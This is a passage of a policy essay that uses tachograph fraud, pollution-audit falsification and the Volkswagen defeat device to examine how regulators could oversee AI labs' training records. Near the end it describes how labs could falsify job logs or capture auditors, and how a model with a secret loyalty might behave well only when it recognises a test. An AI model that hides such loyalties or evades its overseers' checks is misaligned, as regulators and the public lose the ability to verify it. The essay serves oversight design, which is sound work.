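| Date | Requirement | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2006 | New vehicles need a digital tachograph | Paper discs were easier to falsify |
| 15 June 2019 | New vehicles need a smart tachograph, which records satellite positions and allows remote checks | Digital records didn't show where a day's work began and ended, and inspectors stopped many honest drivers |
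| 21 August 2023 | New vehicles need version 2, which also records border crossings, loading and unloading | Inspectors struggled to check the rules on foreign hauliers' domestic jobs and on drivers posted abroad |
| 31 December 2024 | Vehicles with paper discs or older digital tachographs need version 2 for international work | Older vehicles lacked the new records |
| 18 August 2025 | Vehicles with version 1 need version 2 for international work | Drivers still had to enter border crossings by hand |
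| 1 July 2026 | Vans over 2.5 tonnes need version 2 to carry goods abroad | Hauliers could use vans to stay outside the rules |

According to the Luxembourg government's notice *Tachographs for international goods transport* (transports.public.lu), the 2026 rule applies only to vans carrying goods for somebody else. Vans had been too light to fall under the rules, much as the engineer's job is too small to reach compute thresholds.

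Drivers using paper discs wrote down the places where they started and finished work, but the digital tachographs that replaced the discs recorded only the countries. The Commission's research centre said that inspectors needed the exact places to reconstruct a lorry's day. Smart tachographs automatically record the position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving.

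Inspectors can query a smart tachograph by radio as a lorry passes, which helps them decide which lorries to stop. They receive a short list of warnings, such as a sensor fault, a missing card or an apparent attempt at tampering. The regulation forbids automatic fines based on these warnings, so an inspector must first examine the lorry. According to the transport news site trans.info, inspectors in Slovenia used this technology to identify a driver who had exceeded the daily limit, and they stopped the journey. A similar alert from a data centre could prompt an inspector to check a suspicious server without shutting it down over an innocent fault.

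Replacing old equipment took a long time. A lorry with a paper-disc tachograph could legally work abroad until the end of 2024, more than 18 years after new vehicles had to have digital ones. The refit deadlines don't cover lorries that stay in their own country.

### How much manipulation inspectors find

In 2007 and 2008, inspectors made nine million roadside checks and found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment, roughly one for every 30 checks. Two enforcement associations informally told the European Commission that British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20% of their checks.

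The newer figures are broader but less informative about manipulation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counts 3,564,138 vehicles checked at the roadside and 84,128 companies inspected in 2021 and 2022. Recording equipment accounted for 12% of about three million offences, but this category includes both manipulated and faulty tachographs, and one vehicle can account for several offences.

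None of these figures gives the share of all lorries with a manipulated tachograph. Inspectors can choose which lorries to stop, based on companies' risk ratings and their own experience, and they miss some manipulation.

Suppose 2% of lorries have manipulated tachographs, and inspectors are five times as likely to stop one of these as an honest lorry. The manipulated share of the lorries they stop is then

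(5 × 2) ÷ (5 × 2 + 98) = 9.3%

Inspectors could report a manipulation rate of 4.6% if they stopped lorries at random, missed nothing, and 4.6% of the fleet had manipulated tachographs. They would also report 4.6% if 9.2% of the lorries they stopped had manipulated tachographs and they recognised only half of them. To work out the true rate for the fleet, somebody would need to know how the inspectors chose the lorries and what share of the manipulated tachographs they missed.

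In 2011 the European Commission tried to allow for this by assuming that 2% of the fleet broke the tachograph rules. It put that at 45,000 vehicles, but 2% of the six million vehicles then fitted with tachographs would be 120,000.

Belgian figures show the same difficulty with driving and rest times. The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026) reports that inspectors made 20,456 checks in 2025, down from 29,190 in 2015, while the offences they found rose by 75% to 6,760. Offences per 100 checks therefore rose from about 13 to 33. Drivers may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have become better at choosing whom to stop.

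Manipulation also makes up a small part of what the police find. Trans.info reports that during one operation police found 537 manipulated digital tachographs and 7,119 lorry drivers who had broken the limits on driving hours. Manipulation may be much rarer than driving too long, or much harder to detect.

An overseer of AI labs should therefore make some inspections random to estimate how common violations are, and choose the rest on suspicion. Otherwise a low number of detected violations could mean either that the labs are honest or that the inspectors are looking in the wrong places.

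### Workshops and employers that take part

The approved workshop is a weak point because the haulier pays it. Its position is much like that of the supervisor in Tirole's model of collusion. The European Commission cites an estimate that about 30% of the workshops in the old paper-disc network had been involved in fraud. Governments tried to exclude those workshops when they approved the network for digital tachographs, but inspectors later questioned the new network's honesty too. A workshop could develop a close business relationship with a haulier after its approval, and some hauliers owned the workshops that calibrated their tachographs. The problem seemed especially pronounced in Germany.

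The 2014 regulation requires governments to prevent such conflicts of interest. They must audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops a year. If governments chose that 10% at random each year, a workshop would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding a technical audit for five years.

Audits often miss fraud. The Netherlands has a better test: an inspector sometimes arrives right after a calibration and asks the workshop to repeat it. An overseer could similarly test the audit firm that seals a lab's servers by sending a second firm to examine a few of the servers the same day.

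Some recent cases involve employers. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reports that a targeted check in The Hague found serious offences by both a lorry driver and his employer. The driver was using another person's card and couldn't show his driving and rest times, and the company had broken tachograph rules.

Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026) reports that police in Denmark fined a lorry driver about €14,500 because the lorry had an illegal tachograph and he had made sixteen trips without inserting his card. A working tachograph registers movement even without a card, so a missing card normally leaves a visible gap in the record. An unlogged job leaves no such gap in a lab's job log unless a separate device records when the chips are busy.

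### A roadside check for a data centre

A roadside inspector can see where the lorry is and what it's carrying, which the haulier can't change afterwards. If the record shows the driver resting in Lyon at six o'clock and the inspector finds the lorry in Milan at eight, the record is wrong. The load usually comes with papers, and the sender and recipient may have their own copies.

The closest equivalent in a data centre to a lorry's load is the finished model. An inspector could check whether the hash of the weights in use appears in the approved training record, though this would miss a model that the chief executive kept for private use.

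Electricity use is probably the best equivalent of a vehicle's movement. A meter for the whole building wouldn't reveal a job as small as the engineer's, but a sealed meter on each server would show a burst of activity that an inspector could compare with the job log. A workshop independent of the lab would have to install and test the meters.

The meters would also need to store their readings for weeks so that an inspector could examine earlier days, as a tachograph allows. An inspector who checked only what a server was doing at that moment would have to arrive during the job. The closest equivalent to stopping a lorry would be freezing a server and comparing the weights in its memory with the log. But an inspector who froze a random 1% of the cluster's 12,500 servers at one random moment that day would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of catching the engineer's job.

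Even perfect meters couldn't distinguish an approved job from an unapproved one. Tachographs have a similar limitation, because they detect driving automatically but rely on the driver to record whether a stationary period was work or rest. The European Commission reports that drivers often record unloading as rest. A lab could likewise label an unapproved job as an approved experiment.

Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter the data centre and preserve evidence. In France, police sometimes stopped lorries that showed clear signs of fraud at night, but couldn't have a workshop examine them until morning. If the police let a lorry go, the driver could remove the evidence overnight. In 2009 only 15 of the EU's 27 countries explicitly allowed inspectors to immobilise a vehicle. A lab could erase a server's memory in seconds, so its duty to preserve evidence would have to begin before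 the inspector reached the machine.

In 2021 and 2022, inspectors found 3.8 offences per 100 working days checked at companies' premises, compared with 2.1 at the roadside. The European Commission concludes that checks at premises are more efficient, though the difference could partly reflect which companies inspectors chose to visit.

Occasional checks also deter repeated offences much better than one-off offences. EU countries check about 4.7% of drivers' working days. If inspectors chose those days independently and at random, a driver who broke the rules on 50 days would have a 91% chance of having at least one of them checked. But the engineer needs to break the rules only once, so inspectors would have to check about 91% of a lab's training days to have the same chance of catching her. Checking that many days would be impossible for six million lorries and coaches, but it may be feasible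 for a handful of frontier labs.

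## Emissions monitors on factories, power plants and cars

Nobody knows how many lorries carry a falsified tachograph, because most journeys have no second measurement to compare with the record. Pollution reports are easier to check because researchers can measure smoke and waste water themselves once they leave the site. Researchers have compared their own measurements with reported ones in India, in China and in the car industry, in some cases before and after polluters lost control of the readings.

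### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Private auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

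Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles. They randomly placed 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't refuse.
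- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory complying with the law. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty.

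In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. (*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, gives a 28% reduction for air and water together.) The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors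 found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the experiment shows convincingly that the new rules as a whole caused these changes, but not how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time. The two-year experiment may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the engineers who checked them. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice.

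### China's automatic air monitors

Chinese city governments used to report readings from their own air monitoring stations to the central government, which judged city leaders partly by the results. A city could leave out the worst days or report a lower number. In 2012 the central government began linking the stations to a network that sends it readings in real time and publishes them every hour.

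*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. The cities kept the same PM10 equipment and measuring method, and satellites showed no matching increase in haze, so the earlier reports were almost certainly too low.

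In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) ruled out some other explanations. Cities that chose when to switch could have picked a time of year that disguised their earlier reports, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 nearly always determined the index by which the government judged a city, so officials seem to have falsified the figure that affected their careers.

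The comparison is strong evidence that the new system made reports more accurate, but it can't separate the effect of immediate transmission from that of the automatic alerts introduced at the same time, which flag differences between neighbouring stations. False reporting wasn't universal. The rise was statistically clear in 33 of the 74 cities the researchers could analyse separately, and under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

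Automatic transmission protected readings from tampering on their way to the central government, but the cities still ran the stations. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and others in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into them. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that this didn't make the firms independent, because cities could still hire them for other work. After the reform, the chance that a city would give the firm running its stations a contract in any given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a starting level of 12.5%. (These figures cover only cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018.) When a city signed one of these contracts, its reported pollution fell, but satellite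 readings didn't. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130% of any improvement from the 2016 reform in the cities that signed such contracts. This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence from Gujarat, since cities chose when to sign and nobody observed a firm agreeing to alter a reading. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why reported pollution fell just then while the satellite readings stayed flat.

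The scheme resembles Tirole's model of collusion, with the bribe paid as an ordinary contract. An AI lab could bribe an auditor the same way, even if a regulator chose and paid the auditor, for example by hiring the firm to test its cybersecurity. The regulator would therefore also need to ban other business between labs and their auditors, and other financial ties such as the shares that some compute providers own in labs.

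### Power plants checked by satellite

Many Chinese coal power plants have automatic monitors in their chimneys, which the plants operate themselves. The monitors upload hourly readings to a public website. In July 2014 the limit for sulphur dioxide fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in the heavily populated and polluted "key regions".

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected monitor readings from 256 plants in four provinces and compared some of them with NASA satellite data. Satellites measure sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so the comparison used only the 35 plants that each made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. The table gives the changes after the deadline in log points, which are close to percentages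 for small changes, but a fall of 51 log points is about 40%.

| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9 | +0.4 |

If the two kinds of reading had moved together in the key regions as they did elsewhere, the satellite data should have shown a fall of about 33 log points. They showed roughly no change, with a margin of error of about 20 log points. However, only 190 of the 901 monthly observations came from the key regions, so the result is probably based on seven or eight plants.

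The mismatch is consistent with falsification but doesn't prove it. Karplus and colleagues found no sign that other industry nearby had begun to pollute more, and leaving out the winter heating season didn't change the result. They couldn't rule out that plants had moved production to dirtier boilers without monitors. Every reading could then have been accurate and the record still misleading. A lab's log would be misleading in the same way if the engineer used an unlisted machine.

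Plants in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. But many of them reported missing the new limit, so they can't all have been cheating.

The penalties may have made matters worse. Plants had historically been penalised less for falsifying data than for exceeding the limit, so managers who couldn't meet the standard had a reason to lie. China has since become stricter. Bloomberg's *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data* (2022) reports sentences of six to eighteen months for 47 officials at four steel mills in Tangshan. A year later, the environment ministry publicised six more cases, including that of a carpet company that allegedly tampered with its automatic water monitor (Li, 2023, *Ministry names companies accused of falsifying pollution data*).

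Prosecutors have also pursued people at testing companies. China Daily describes two private companies that invented laboratory results and swapped samples. Courts imposed criminal penalties on the people who controlled the companies and on staff responsible for sampling, analysis and approving reports. GMT8 Press' *The amendment of the two regulations on judicial interpretation promote the restoration* (2026) reports that China's highest court and prosecution service revised their guidance in March 2026 on who can commit the crime of falsifying automatic monitoring data. According to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*, a national regulation in force since January also introduced penalties and distinguished more clearly between government monitoring and companies' monitoring of themselves.

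None of this shows whether the penalties have reduced falsification. Caixin Global's *China uses satellites and AI to ramp up pollution crackdown* (2026) reports that environmental inspections fell by nearly 40% in 2025 while the share that found violations rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. As with the Belgian lorry checks, that share may have risen because inspectors became better at choosing whom to visit.

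### Volkswagen on the road

Carmakers traditionally got new models approved by running them on laboratory rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The council hoped to show European regulators that diesels built for stricter American limits ran cleanly.

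The engineers fitted the cars with portable analysers, drove them through Californian cities, and took one to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them in the California regulator's laboratory.

The two Volkswagens' laboratory results didn't reflect their emissions on the road, and the BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit there, though three cars were too few to show how common the problem was. The engineers couldn't tell why the Volkswagens failed. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year, and it recalled cars for a supposed repair. The regulators retested repaired cars, found that they still failed, and threatened not to approve Volkswagen's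 2016 diesels. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the official test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that engineers had begun developing the software in 2006, after they realised that their new engine couldn't meet the American limits within the budget and schedule. Some of them objected to a senior manager in engine development, who told them to continue and not to get caught. As the investigation advanced, about 40 employees destroyed documents.

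The plea doesn't establish that the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, knew from the start. He has denied wrongdoing, and a German court suspended his trial in 2024 because of his health. In May 2025 the same court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. The engineers who objected in 2006 were in a similar position to the engineer in the running example. Their objections reached a manager with the authority to stop the scheme, but it continued for nearly nine years.

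The threat of a large fine hadn't stopped the company either. American law already allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars that regulators first identified. Such a penalty does little to deter people who expect to pass every test. A second measurement, which the company had neither arranged nor paid for, exposed the cheating, and regulators were able to force an explanation because they could withhold approval.

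Regulators then began taking the second measurement routinely. Within days of announcing the violations, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under conditions they couldn't predict. The European Union added road tests with portable equipment, for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

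### Which lessons apply to training records

Gujarat's changes to how auditors were chosen and paid would be the easiest to copy, because they don't depend on anything specific to pollution. AI labs could pay into a fund that assigned auditors to them at random and paid a flat fee. The main difficulty is the size of the market. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in any year, but perhaps only three could audit a frontier lab's training. Each would expect to audit the same lab about every third year, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at a lab.

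**Automation.** China's experience supports sending log entries to an outsider while a job runs, before anyone at the lab can edit them. The entries could still be false. A job system might record the hash of the approved data while training on something else, much as gauze in a sensor distorts its readings.

Even accurate monitors can draw attention away from what they don't cover. Chinese cities concentrated their clean-up near automated monitoring stations, according to a policy bulletin from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025). A lab might similarly follow its rules on the audited cluster and become careless elsewhere.

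**Repeating the measurement** is harder to transfer to AI training. When engineers in Gujarat returned ten days after the auditor, the factory was usually still running and polluting, so they could measure its emissions again. A finished training job emits nothing to remeasure, and a second auditor who reads the same false log will reach the same false conclusion. Recomputing stretches of training is the closest substitute, but it works only for declared jobs.

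**Measuring from outside.** The satellite studies depended on pollution leaving the site, and even then the satellites could usefully check only 35 of the 256 power plants. A data centre's power draw doesn't reveal what a model is learning, and the engineer's job would be lost among thousands of others.

A deployed model's behaviour is the closest equivalent to a car's exhaust, because anyone with a customer account can sample it, much as the West Virginia engineers could drive an ordinary car. The Volkswagen case suggests testing through ordinary accounts with realistic tasks rather than a published set of questions, since a model with a secret loyalty might also behave well when it recognises a test. But unlike nitrogen oxide emissions, loyalty has no unit of measurement or legal limit, so a few strange answers wouldn't prove that anyone had altered the model.

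**Penalties.** A false record has to cost the lab more than an honest admission. Suppose a lab that has run an unapproved job can either admit it and pay a penalty V or falsify the log. If p is again the chance of exposure and F the penalty if exposed, admitting it is cheaper only if

p × F > V

If a company gains $10 million by cheating and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than $200 million to deter it. Chinese power plants once faced penalties smaller than the gain, so lying was cheaper even if exposure was certain. When a training job leaves no trace outside the lab, the chance of being caught depends mostly on whether somebody talks. The Volkswagen case isn't encouraging, because as far as is publicly known, no employee told a regulator until August 2015.
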